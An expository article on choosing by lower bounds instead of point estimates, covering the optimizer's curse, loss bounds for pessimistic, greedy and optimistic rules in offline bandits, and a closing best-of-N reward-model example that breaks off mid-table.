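# Maximising a lower bound instead of an estimate: how pessimism limits the loss from estimation error

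## Choosing by an estimate, and why the chosen option disappoints

Pessimistic choice is a rule for picking among options whose values are uncertain. The chooser works out a lower bound for each option, meaning a value that the option very probably reaches, and takes the option with the highest lower bound. The more obvious rule is to take the option with the highest estimated value. Researchers in statistics and machine learning study pessimistic choice mainly for cases where the data have already been collected and nobody can try the options first, as when a company must decide from old click records what its website should recommend.

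*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2024) gives the example of two restaurants, one with an average rating of 5 from five reviews and the other with 4.8 from a thousand. A diner who goes by the average picks the first, but five reviews are weak evidence. A restaurant that 55% of customers rate 5 and the rest rate 1 has a true average of 3.2, yet its first five reviews will all be fives about one time in twenty.

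The amount to subtract can be calculated from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. For n independent ratings between 1 and 5, subtracting 4 × √(ln 20 / 2n) from their average gives a number that exceeds the restaurant's true average at most 5% of the time. The deduction is 2.19 with five reviews and 0.15 with a thousand. The restaurant with the perfect score drops to 2.81 and the other to 4.65, so the pessimistic diner chooses the one with a thousand reviews.

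This diner may well be making a mistake. If the restaurant with five reviews truly deserves a 4.9 and the other a 4.8, the diner loses a tenth of a point by being pessimistic. But if the restaurant with five reviews is the love-it-or-hate-it place, a diner who goes by the average loses 1.6 points.

### The terms

Write x for an option. The *true objective* f(x) is the real value of x, which the chooser wants to be high but cannot observe. The *estimate* f̂(x) is the value that data or a model assigns to x: 5 and 4.8 for the two restaurants. The *penalty* b(x) is the amount the chooser subtracts to allow for error in the estimate, here 2.19 and 0.15. What remains is the *lower bound*:

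L(x) = f̂(x) − b(x)

The *greedy choice* is the option with the highest estimate, and the *pessimistic choice* is the option with the highest lower bound. We compare them by their *loss*, which is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. Machine-learning papers usually call this regret or suboptimality. *Overestimation* is the amount by which an estimate, or a supposed lower bound, exceeds the true value.

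Penalties often come from a confidence interval, a range around an estimate that allows for chance variation in the data. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if an analyst computes many 95% intervals in valid applications, on average 95% of them will contain the true value. People routinely misread the "95%" as the chance that a particular interval contains the true value.

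A bound is valid only if the reviews are independent and the analyst did not select results after seeing them. Choosing the best-looking option is that kind of selection, so a pessimistic chooser wants a *valid lower bound*, one that is at or below the true value for every option at once, with a stated probability. The two restaurant bounds each fail at most 5% of the time, so both hold at least 90% of the time. With a thousand restaurants and the same formula, up to fifty bounds could fail on average, so the penalties would have to grow.

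### The optimizer's curse

An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average out to zero. Even when all the estimates are unbiased, the highest one tends to be too high, so a chooser can't take it at face value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints that paper's main example.

Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each of them separately, without bias, and with a standard error (the typical size of a mistake) of 1. The errors follow the usual bell curve. If the analyst picks one option before seeing the estimates, its estimate will be too high half the time and too low half the time.

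The highest of the three estimates falls below zero only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. In the other seven cases, it is too high. Across all cases, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

Each estimate is unbiased for an option fixed before the data arrive, but here the data determine which option we choose. An error that raises an option's estimate makes us more likely to choose it. Since the three options have the same true value, the errors alone determine which one we choose.

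The effect grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. In the same set-up, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. These figures scale with the standard error. If estimates are typically off by $1 million, the best-looking of ten equal projects will seem worth about $1.5 million more than it is. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) notes that the same inflation arises when someone tests several machine-learning models on one shared set of examples and keeps the top scorer, and gives an exact formula that adds up the inflation observation by observation.

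The curse does not depend on the options being equal. Ben-Haim gives a short proof. Let g be the greedy choice and x* the option that is truly best. Then

f̂(g) − f(g) ≥ f̂(g) − f(x*) ≥ f̂(x*) − f(x*)

The left-hand inequality holds because x* is worth at least as much as g, and the right-hand one because g has the highest estimate. If the estimate of x* is unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the overestimation of the greedy choice averages zero or more. The average is strictly positive if another option's estimate sometimes exceeds that of x*, a condition that nearly always holds in practice.

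The chosen option tends to disappoint less when the options' estimates share the same errors. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by half a unit on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is too high half the time and too low half the time, so it has no bias. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing one oil field, which may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is in the ground. An error in that guess raises or lowers the estimates for all the plans together, so it doesn't favour any one of them.

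### Earlier versions of the idea

The effect was first described in the oil industry. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that the company that wins an auction for drilling rights tends to be the one that overvalued them most. Thaler's *The Winner's Curse* (1988) recounts this history, including the engineers' remark that the industry had earned less in the Gulf of Mexico since 1950 than it would have from a local credit union. A formal model in *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) supported their hypothesis and extended it well beyond oil leases. Brown had noticed in 1974 that even without rival bidders, a firm that selects a few investment projects from many will tend to earn less than it projected, even if the projections are unbiased across the whole set. Harrison and March generalised this in 1984 and called it "postdecision surprise". Thaler applies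 their result to a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better the person it hires, and the more likely that person is to fall short of expectations.

### Disappointment and loss

In the hiring example, the department gets a better colleague but is also more disappointed, which could not happen if the curse came from choosing badly.

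*Disappointment* is the estimate of the chosen option minus its true value. Loss, as defined above, compares the chosen option with the best one available. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the terminology is inconsistent: Ben-Haim uses "regret" for disappointment, while most machine-learning papers use it for loss. In the example with three worthless options, the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, so the average disappointment is 0.85. The loss is zero because no other option was worth more. Loss can also occur without disappointment. A diner who picks the restaurant rated 4.8 and gets a 4.8 meal is not disappointed, but has lost a tenth of a point if the restaurant next door was a 4.9.

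Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. The problem is that the optimizer's forecast is too optimistic, and its decisions need not be bad. If that were the only problem, we could lower our expectations and keep choosing the same way.

Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with standard errors of 1. An error in their simulation made the disappointment figures in their 2006 article too low. For Δ = 1, the article gives 0.22 instead of 0.54. The table uses the corrected values from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The last column follows by arithmetic, since a wrong pick is worth at least Δ and at most 2Δ less than the best option.

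| Spacing Δ | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | all equal | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 66% | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 to 0.32 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.06 to 0.12 |

As the options spread apart in value, disappointment keeps falling, but loss rises from zero and then falls. When the options are nearly equal, mistakes are common but each one loses little. Wider gaps make mistakes more serious but also rarer, so loss is greatest at intermediate gaps.

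### Why equal penalties change nothing

Subtracting the same amount from every estimate can remove the disappointment, but it doesn't reduce the loss. In the example with three worthless options, subtracting 0.85 from each estimate makes the winner's adjusted estimate average zero, which matches its true value. But the estimates stay in the same order, so the pessimistic choice is the same as the greedy one and has the same loss.

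More generally, a pessimistic chooser prefers option A to option B when

f̂(A) − f̂(B) > b(A) − b(B)

Only the difference between the penalties matters. An option that the chooser knows less about has to look better by at least the extra penalty that it carries. For the restaurants the lead is 0.2 and the extra penalty is 2.03, so the perfect score loses by a wide margin. By the same formula, that restaurant would need 191 reviews, all of them fives, to overtake its rival. (This is rather harsh. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the widest possible spread of ratings, whatever the reviews look like, and a sharper method would ask for fewer.)

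A standard form of this problem is the *bandit problem*, a choice among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, each of which pays an unknown average reward. Here the data are fixed in advance. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) score each arm by its sample average plus α/√n, where n is the number of observations of that arm. Setting α to zero gives the greedy choice, and a negative α of suitable size gives the pessimistic one. A positive α gives an optimistic rule, which favours the arms that the chooser knows least about. Optimism can be sensible for someone who will choose again and can learn from the result, but here no more data will arrive. Xiao and colleagues note that two arms with equal numbers of observations get the same adjustment, so all of these rules then agree with the greedy choice.

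Managers face a similar asymmetry. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, imagines a boss comparing the firm's current policy, whose profit is known, with a new policy that an employee has evaluated with some error. In one case the current policy is worth 100, new policies are worth 90 on average, and the spread of their true values and the typical measurement error are both 15. The boss should then require a measured value of at least 110 before switching. This threshold comes from Bayesian reasoning, which pulls a noisy estimate towards the average for new policies, much like the remedy that Smith and Winkler propose for the curse, so it is not a lower bound in the sense used here. But it depends on the same imbalance in knowledge. If the boss had only an estimate for the current policy too, the bias against change would disappear.

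In practice the imbalance is common. A recommender system shows some items far more often than others, so it has a lot of data on a few items and very little on the rest. The amount of data that bears on an option is usually called its *coverage*. When coverage is uneven, the greedy choice can be much worse than another available option, as well as worse than its own estimate. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with a bandit in which one arm is worth nothing. The data contain few observations of that arm, so its estimate can be far too high, which leads the greedy chooser to pick it over a much better arm.

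A pessimistic chooser can avoid a large loss without finding the best arm. In a three-armed example from *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), arm 1 is the best. The greedy choice is arm 2, which leads to a large loss. The pessimistic choice is arm 3, and its loss stays within a limit that depends only on the uncertainty about arm 1.

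## How the error at the best option bounds the loss

The pessimistic chooser in the last example missed the best arm but still lost little. Whenever the lower bound is valid, the loss is at most the gap between the best option's true value and its lower bound. Errors in the estimates of the other options, however large, don't change this limit. The proof takes a few lines and assumes nothing about what the options are.

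### The proof

Let x* be the best option and p the pessimistic choice. The loss is f(x*) − f(p). If we subtract L(x*) and L(p) and add them back, the loss becomes a sum of three brackets:

f(x*) − f(p) = [f(x*) − L(x*)] + [L(x*) − L(p)] + [L(p) − f(p)]

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, use this split to explain why maximising a lower bound makes sense. The second bracket is zero or negative because p has the highest lower bound of all the options, including x*. The third is zero or negative because a valid lower bound never exceeds the true value of any option, and p is one of the options. Dropping both leaves

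f(x*) − f(p) ≤ f(x*) − L(x*)

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to p, so we don't need to know which option the chooser will take.

To put a number on this, suppose that every estimate is within b(x) of the truth, so that |f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ b(x) for each x. Then f̂(x) − b(x) is a valid lower bound. The estimate of x* is too low by at most b(x*), and the chooser has subtracted another b(x*) from it, so L(x*) is at most 2b(x*) below the true value. Therefore

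f(x*) − f(p) ≤ 2b(x*)

The proof uses only part of the assumption. It requires that we overestimate no option by more than the penalty and that we underestimate x* by no more than the penalty. We could underestimate every other option by any amount and the limit would still hold.

For the third bracket, the proof needs a bound that holds for every option at once, because the data determine p. In *Policy Learning with Confidence*, Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose the pessimistic rule for economic policy. Their bounds hold for all the candidate policies together, so they also hold for the selected policy without further correction. The chooser can then report L(p), instead of f̂(p), as a value that the selected policy reaches with the stated probability.

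The chooser can't calculate 2b(x*), since nobody knows which option is x*. The loss also can't exceed the highest value of f̂(x) + b(x) for any option, minus L(p), which the chooser can calculate. For the two restaurants, no true average can be above 5 and the chosen restaurant's lower bound is 4.65, so if that bound holds, the pessimistic diner loses at most 0.35. The formula 2b(x*) is more useful for deciding what data to collect, because good data on the best option are enough to keep the loss small, even if the data on everything else are poor.

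Xiao and colleagues prove the 2b(x*) inequality in one line of a footnote. They believe specialists already knew the result, but they could not find an earlier paper that contains it. They add that it holds for any problem of choosing from data.

### The greedy choice

The same steps work for the greedy choice g, with f̂ in place of L:

f(x*) − f(g) = [f(x*) − f̂(x*)] + [f̂(x*) − f̂(g)] + [f̂(g) − f(g)]

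The first bracket is at most b(x*). The second is again zero or negative, because g has the highest estimate. The third can be positive, because f̂ is not a lower bound, but it is at most b(g). The loss is therefore at most b(x*) + b(g).

The third bracket is the disappointment from the previous section, so this equation connects the optimizer's curse to the loss. If the estimate of x* is unbiased, the first bracket averages zero, and the average loss can't exceed the average disappointment. In the earlier table, the average loss for a spacing of 3.0 was between 0.06 and 0.12. The average disappointment in that row is 0.07, so the average loss must be between 0.06 and 0.07.

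*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* splits the loss in a similar way for problems with many steps, where each error is a sum over the steps. It calls the error at the best option "intrinsic uncertainty" and the middle bracket "optimization error". It calls the error at the chosen option "spurious correlation", because the estimates and the choice depend on the same data. A valid lower bound removes the spurious correlation from the limit on the loss and leaves the intrinsic uncertainty.

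The limit for the greedy choice, b(x*) + b(g), is smaller than 2b(x*) if we know g better than x*. But we don't know which option g will be before seeing the results, and options with large errors are the most likely to have the highest estimate by chance. A guarantee given in advance therefore has to allow for the largest penalty, which makes it b(x*) + max b(x).

The optimistic rule takes the option u with the highest f̂(x) + b(x). Since f(x*) ≤ f̂(x*) + b(x*) ≤ f̂(u) + b(u) ≤ f(u) + 2b(u), the rule's loss is at most 2b(u).

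| Rule | Score it maximises | Limit on the loss | Limit known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | f̂(x) − b(x) | 2b(x*) | 2b(x*) |
| Greedy | f̂(x) | b(x*) + b(chosen) | b(x*) + largest b |
| Optimistic | f̂(x) + b(x) | 2b(chosen) | 2 × largest b |

If all the penalties are equal, the three limits are the same. The table also shows why optimism suits someone who will choose again. The limit for the optimistic rule depends on b(chosen), which shrinks as trying the chosen option produces more data about it, but stays the same if the data is fixed.

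Chernozhukov and colleagues' guarantee for the greedy rule depends on the largest standard error among all the policies, whereas their guarantee for the pessimistic rule depends on the standard error of the best policy, or the smallest such error if several policies tie for best. They apply the pessimistic rule to 14 US social programmes, six for people aged 25 and under and eight for older people, using estimates from randomised trials of the benefit per dollar of net government cost. In each age group, the greedy rule would put the whole budget into the programme with the highest estimate. Splitting the budget makes the estimated return more precise, because the errors of independent studies partly cancel, so a pessimistic planner may accept a slightly lower estimate.

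### An example with 101 arms

Suppose one arm has a true mean of 0.5 and 10,000 observations. Each of a hundred other arms has one observation, which is 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0.

The good arm's average will be very close to 0.5, so the greedy chooser picks a poor arm if any of them shows a 1. On average 25 of the hundred do, and the chance that none does is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about three in ten trillion. The greedy chooser therefore almost certainly loses 0.25.

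For the pessimistic choice we need penalties. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, derive one from Hoeffding's inequality that covers all the arms together:

b = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

Here K is the number of arms, n is the number of observations of the arm in question, and δ is the probability that any of the K estimates is off by more than its penalty. With 101 arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.02 for the good arm and 2.04 for each of the others. The good arm's lower bound is about 0.48. A poor arm's is at most 1 − 2.04 = −1.04, even if its one observation was a 1. So the pessimistic chooser takes the good arm and loses nothing. (A lower bound of −1.04 is a strange thing to give an average that can't be negative, but raising it to zero would not change the choice.)

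The limits in the table are 0.04 for the pessimistic rule and 2.06 for the greedy one. The second limit is useless, since no arm can be worth more than 1.

The greedy chooser needs more data on the poor arms. With 100 observations of each, which would roughly double the size of the dataset, the chance of a greedy mistake would be below one in 300, by Hoeffding's inequality. More data on the good arm would not help, because even with a million observations of it instead of 10,000, some poor arm would still have an observed reward of 1. The pessimistic chooser gets the right answer without the extra observations.

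Adding arms makes little difference to the pessimistic guarantee, because K appears only inside a logarithm. With a million arms instead of 101, the limit rises from 0.04 to 0.06.

The 5% chance that some estimate is off by more than its penalty can also be reduced without raising the penalties much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average loss is at most 2b(x*) + δ, since the loss can't exceed 1 even in that case. With δ = 0.05 this limit is 0.09. Lowering δ to one in 10,000 raises the good arm's penalty only from 0.020 to 0.027, and the limit falls to 0.054.

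Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a more extreme example with 1,000 arms. The good arm has a mean of 0.99 and 10,000 observations, and the others each have a mean of 0.01 and one observation. In all but about four of every 100,000 datasets, at least one poor arm's single observation is a 1, so the greedy chooser picks a poor arm and loses 0.98.

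They concede that this may look contrived, with so many arms and such lopsided data, but argue that choosing a policy is often like this. With 20 situations and two possible actions in each, there are over a million policies that always take the same action in the same situation. Only a few of them may have produced the data, for instance if the data record what experts did. The analogy is loose because policies that share actions also share data, while separate arms do not.

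### Comparing with a good option instead of the best one

A limit of 2b(x*) is not much use if we know little about the best option. Suppose the best arm is worth 0.60 and has a penalty of 0.30, while another arm is worth 0.58 and has a penalty of 0.01. The limit on the loss is then 0.60, the whole value of the best arm. But the pessimistic choice loses at most 0.04, because the second arm's lower bound is at least 0.56 and the chosen arm's lower bound is at least as high.

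We can build this into the proof by running it through any option x instead of x*:

f(x*) − f(p) = [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − L(x)] + [L(x) − L(p)] + [L(p) − f(p)]

The last two brackets are zero or negative for the same reasons as before, and the second is at most 2b(x). Since this works for every x, we can take whichever gives the lowest limit:

f(x*) − f(p) ≤ min over x of { f(x*) − f(x) + 2b(x) }

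In the example, the second arm gives a limit of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The chooser doesn't need to know which option gives the lowest limit, or even that such an option exists.

By the same inequality, the pessimistic choice is worse than x by at most 2b(x), for every option x at once. Rashidinejad and colleagues make this point about arms that the data cover well, whether or not those arms are optimal. If a hospital's records come from doctors who nearly always gave the same treatment, we know a lot about that treatment, so the pessimistic choice will be nearly as good as that treatment, or better.

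Copying the doctors would do about as well here, but pessimism does better when the records are of mixed quality. Buckman and colleagues consider a dataset with a few examples from an expert and many random actions. A program that imitates the data will get worse as the number of random actions grows. A pessimistic program also uses how well each action turned out, so the random actions don't make it worse.

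A good option whose value is known accurately doesn't protect the greedy choice in the same way. The limit on the greedy choice's loss becomes the minimum over x of f(x*) − f(x) + b(x), plus the largest penalty over all options, and that last term stays the same however good the comparison option x is.

### Overestimates do more harm than underestimates

So far we have assumed that the errors stay within known penalties. Theorem 1 of Buckman and colleagues drops that assumption. Let f̂ be any score at all, and let c be the option with the highest score. Then

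f(x*) − f(c) ≤ inf over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + sup over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

The infimum (inf) and supremum (sup) extend the minimum and maximum to infinite sets of options, which may not have a minimum or maximum. The proof uses the same four-bracket split as before, with f̂ in place of L. The last bracket is the overestimation of the chosen option. We can't drop it this time, so we replace it with the largest overestimation of any option.

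The infimum is small if there is at least one good option that the score does not underestimate by much, whereas the supremum is small only if the score overestimates no option by much. With a thousand options, we could badly underestimate 999 of them and lose nothing, as long as the remaining one is the best, its score is accurate and no score is too high. But a single large overestimate can be enough to make us choose a bad option.

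No better limit is possible using only these two quantities. Suppose option 0 is worth 0, option 1 is worth 1, and both have a score of 1. The infimum is 0 and the supremum is 1, so the loss is at most 1. If the chooser breaks the tie in favour of option 0, the loss is exactly 1. (The paper's proof breaks the tie in favour of option 1, which must be a slip, since the loss would then be zero.)

If the score is a valid lower bound, it never overestimates an option's value, so the supremum is at most zero and we recover the result for the pessimistic choice. Subtracting the same penalty from every option's score leaves the limit unchanged, because it raises the infimum and lowers the supremum by the same amount.

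A chooser can also be pessimistic by degrees, by maximising f̂(x) − αb(x) for some strength α between 0 and 1. If the estimates are within b(x) of the truth, this score is too low by at most (1 + α)b(x) and too high by at most (1 − α)b(x). Putting these into Theorem 1 gives Theorem 3 of the same paper, which in the present notation is

loss ≤ inf over x of { f(x*) − f(x) + (1 + α)b(x) } + (1 − α) × sup over x of b(x)

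Setting α to 0 gives the greedy limit on the loss, and setting it to 1 gives the pessimistic one. In between, raising α makes the limit depend more on uncertainty about the good option and less on uncertainty about the least-known one. In the 101-arm example, the limit is 2.06 at α = 0, 1.05 at α = 0.5 and 0.04 at α = 1.

The theorem's limit on the loss never rises as α increases. For any comparison option x, raising α adds to the limit in proportion to b(x) and subtracts in proportion to the largest b, which is at least as big as b(x). Full strength therefore always gives the lowest limit. Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies between the two extremes, but this can't follow from the theorem.

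Still, they may be right about actual losses. The penalties allow for errors much larger than the typical one, so a chooser who subtracts them in full may needlessly pass over a good option. In the 101-arm example, any α above about 0.25 leads to the right arm, but at α = 0.3 the theorem still limits the loss only to 1.45, which is too large to guarantee anything.

### Why the greedy choice can keep losing

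As that last case shows, a limit of 1.45 is compatible with a loss of zero, so a rule with a high limit might do better than a rule with a low one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own comparison of the greedy, pessimistic and optimistic rules, which rests on upper limits. To show that the greedy choice does badly, we need a case where its loss is *at least* some amount.

For any number of observations N from 500 upwards and any loss below 0.3, Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a bandit problem in which the greedy choice loses at least that much on average (Proposition 1). About 91% of the observations are of the best arm, so the data look very favourable.

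With N = 500, the construction has N³ = 125 million arms. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.6. Each of the others gives 0.63 or nothing with equal probability, so its average reward is 0.315. Each observation has a 91% chance of coming from the best arm, and otherwise comes from one of the others, picked at random.

On average, about 45 of the 500 observations will be of poor arms, and the chance of fewer than 20 is under 0.4%. There are so many poor arms that the chance of seeing any of them twice is below one in 100,000. So we almost always have at least 20 poor arms with exactly one observation each. The chance that none of these shows 0.63 is at most one in a million. If one does, it beats the best arm's 0.6, so the greedy chooser takes a poor arm and loses 0.285.

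The greedy choice is wrong more than 99% of the time, with an average loss of about 0.28. The estimate for the best arm is always exact, so all of the loss comes from overestimating the chosen arm.

The pessimistic chooser handles this problem well. At 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.16 for the best arm and 3.34 for an arm with one observation. As N grows, the upper bound on the pessimistic chooser's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log N / N), while the greedy chooser's loss does not change.

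The problem in the proposition changes with N, and with 1,000 observations it has a billion arms. In any one bandit with a finite number of arms, if each arm keeps getting observations, all the averages eventually settle and the greedy choice becomes correct. The proposition therefore doesn't describe a greedy chooser who faces one problem and never learns from more data.

However, "eventually" can mean a very large sample. Li and colleagues construct a single bandit with A arms in which the greedy loss stays above a constant for every sample size up to 2^A. The best arm always gives a reward of 0.99 and gets half the observations on average. The second arm gets a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, and each of these other arms gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability.

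For any sample size n from 8 to 2^A, there is some arm that we expect to see between one and two times. The chance of seeing it exactly once is at least 10%, and half the time that one observation is a 1. The arm's average is then 1, which beats 0.99, so the greedy chooser picks an arm worth 0.5 and loses 0.49. The average loss is therefore at least 0.02, and is in fact higher because other rarely seen arms can cause the same mistake. As n grows, that arm's average becomes more accurate, but the next arm is then seen just often enough to cause the same problem. With 50 arms, this continues until n reaches about 10¹⁵. Once n reaches 200, the pessimistic choice has an average loss of at most a constant times √(log(An) / n), which keeps shrinking as n grows.

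These cases are constructed, so we can't infer from them how often real problems are similar. Buckman and colleagues argue that most are. A typical task has far more bad policies than good ones, and far too little data to evaluate most of them. A greedy chooser will overestimate some of the poorly known policies and pick one of them, which is likely to be bad because most policies are. This argument about typical tasks is plausible, but it isn't a theorem.

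Pessimism can also lose more than greedy choice. Suppose one arm has a mean of 0.5 and 10,000 observations, and another always returns 1 but has been observed only once. The greedy chooser takes the second arm and loses nothing, while the pessimistic chooser takes the first and loses 0.5. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the best arm now has a large penalty and the bound 2b(x*) is about 3.

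Such cases can also affect the worst-case comparison. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (2025) considers two products, one observed once and the other twice. The largest possible loss under the optimistic rule is at least 1/4, compared with 1/8 under the greedy rule. The paper states that a similar counterexample exists for the pessimistic rule.

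## When an approximate maximiser is good enough

The proofs so far assume that the chooser finds the option with the highest score. That is easy with 101 arms, but nobody can check every possible policy or every answer a language model might give. A real search usually stops at an option that scores well but may not score highest.

Let q be the option that the search finds, and suppose its lower bound is within ε of the highest one. We can put q in place of p in the three-bracket proof. The middle bracket is now L(x*) − L(q), which is at most ε because L(x*) can't be above the highest lower bound. The rest of the proof stays the same, so

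f(x*) − f(q) ≤ 2b(x*) + ε

This is more cautious than it needs to be. The middle bracket compares q with x*, and x* often doesn't have the highest lower bound. If L(q) is at least L(x*), the search error adds nothing to the limit. If L(q) is lower, it adds only the difference between the two. In fact, since L(q) never exceeds f(q), we can write

f(x*) − f(q) ≤ f(x*) − L(q)

Suppose the best option is worth 0.80 and has an estimate of 0.70 and a penalty of 0.10, so its lower bound is 0.60. Another option has the highest lower bound, 0.68. If the search stops at an option with a lower bound of 0.63, it falls 0.05 short of the maximum, but the loss is at most 0.80 − 0.63 = 0.17, which is within the original guarantee of 2b(x*) = 0.20. That guarantee holds for any shortfall up to 0.08. If the search stops at 0.55 instead, the loss is at most 0.25, whereas the first formula would have given a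 limit of 0.33.

The chooser doesn't know L(x*), so can't tell how large this margin is. But if f(x*) has a known ceiling, such as the maximum rating of 5, the chooser can tell when it is safe to stop searching. In a city with a thousand restaurants, the deduction for a restaurant with a thousand reviews has to rise from 0.15 to 0.28 for all the lower bounds to hold at once 95% of the time. A diner can then stop at the first such restaurant rated 4.8, whose lower bound is 4.52, and lose at most 0.48.

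The earlier guarantee relative to a well-known option x also holds when the search is incomplete, as long as L(q) is at least L(x). A hospital can meet this condition by starting its search from its usual treatment and moving only to treatments with higher lower bounds.

### Replacing a baseline

A valid lower bound L holds for every option at once, so f(q) ≥ L(q) with the stated probability, however the search found q. If the current policy is worth 0.50 and L(q) is 0.55, switching to q gains at least 0.05 with that probability, even if q is far from the best option.

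Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built an algorithm around this idea. The user sets a required level of performance and an acceptable error probability δ. The algorithm returns a new policy only if the lower bound on its performance reaches the required level, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. Any search method can propose the candidate policy.

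The search for a single candidate policy uses a fifth of the data, and the test of that policy uses the rest. Because the search doesn't use the test data, the bound has to hold for only that one policy.

When there are many options, splitting the data like this raises the penalty less than covering them all together would. With Hoeffding penalties, testing on four fifths of the data raises the penalty by 12%, whereas covering a million options at 95% confidence would more than double it. But the search has less data, and the certificate covers only the candidate. The guarantee of 2b(x*) no longer applies, because the search may have missed a much better option.

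Thomas and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to build momentum to climb a hill. With their strictest bound and δ = 0.05, the algorithm never changed the policy when it had 50 recorded runs. With 900 it improved the policy, and with 5,000 it found an optimal one. They also tested a version that repeats the process as new data arrive. It accepted a policy below the required level in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never did so in a small grid world or in a simulation based on a company's advertising data.

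Errors can accumulate over repeated rounds. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) put the chance of at least one bad acceptance in k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 0.05, the risk over ten rounds could be as high as 50%, although the observed error rates were far lower.

In these experiments, the required level was itself an estimate of the starting policy's performance. If that estimate was too low, a new policy could pass the test and still perform worse than the starting policy.

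### Searching harder

Now suppose that the search maximises the estimate, and finds an option q whose estimate is within ε of the highest. The same steps as before give

f(x*) − f(q) ≤ b(x*) + b(q) + ε

A more thorough search makes ε smaller, but it can also lead to an option with a larger b(q). In the example with 101 arms, a greedy chooser might start with the good arm and then look at the poor arms one at a time, always keeping the arm with the highest average. The chance that the chooser has switched to a poor arm is 25% after looking at one, 76% after five and 99.7% after twenty. The average loss rises from 0.06 to 0.19 to 0.25, even though every switch raises the estimate.

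A chooser who compares lower bounds never leaves the good arm, whose lower bound is 0.48 while all the others are below −1. More generally, searching longer can only raise the highest lower bound found so far, so the limit f(x*) − L(q) never gets worse. (This assumes that the penalties cover all the options from the outset. If the chooser increases them as the search goes on, L(q) can fall.)

The true value of the choice can still fall. Suppose the search first finds an option with a true value of 0.70 and a lower bound of 0.50, and then one with a true value of 0.58 and a lower bound of 0.55. The pessimistic chooser switches to the second option and loses 0.12 in true value, even though the guaranteed value rises by 0.05.

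### When the search never sees the best option

Let S be the set of options that the search considers, and let s be the truly best option in S. The loss then has two parts:

f(x*) − f(q) = [f(x*) − f(s)] + [f(s) − f(q)]

The first is the search part, which no rule for choosing within S can reduce. The second is the estimation part. By the earlier proofs, applied within S, the pessimistic choice loses at most 2b(s) on this part, and the greedy choice loses at most b(s) + b(q).

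Making S larger can only reduce the search part, but its effect on the estimation part depends on the rule. Buckman and colleagues' Theorem 1 still holds if we take the infimum and supremum over S alone. Adding options can lower the infimum, but it can also raise the supremum, which is the largest overestimation. With a valid lower bound, the supremum is never above zero, so only the effect on the infimum matters for the guarantee.

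### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling from a language model is a good example of this trade-off. A user draws N answers to the same question, scores each one with a reward model, and keeps the answer with the highest score. This is the greedy choice from a random set of candidates, and N measures how hard the user searches. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) works out how the loss from this method depends on N.

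The quality of the reward model can be measured by its mean squared error, σ², over the answers that the language model gives. This average can hide large errors on rare answers. If the language model gives an answer with probability p, the average weights the squared error on that answer by p, so the score can be off by as much as σ/√p. A sample of N answers will often include one with a probability of around 1/N, and its score could be off by about σ√N.

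Best-of-N can really lose about that much. For any N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with three possible answers in which its average loss is at least 0.39 × √(Nσ²), or 0.39 if that is smaller. Here is their construction for N = 2,500 and σ = 0.01, with a good answer that the model gives one time in ten:

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 0.978 |
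| Overrated | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Worthless | 0.8998 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model is very accurate on average, but it ranks the overrated answer first. With 2,500 draws, the overrated answer comes up 39% of the time, and best-of-N then always picks it. We can calculate the loss for other values of N too:

| Draws | Search part | Estimation part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
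| 10 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
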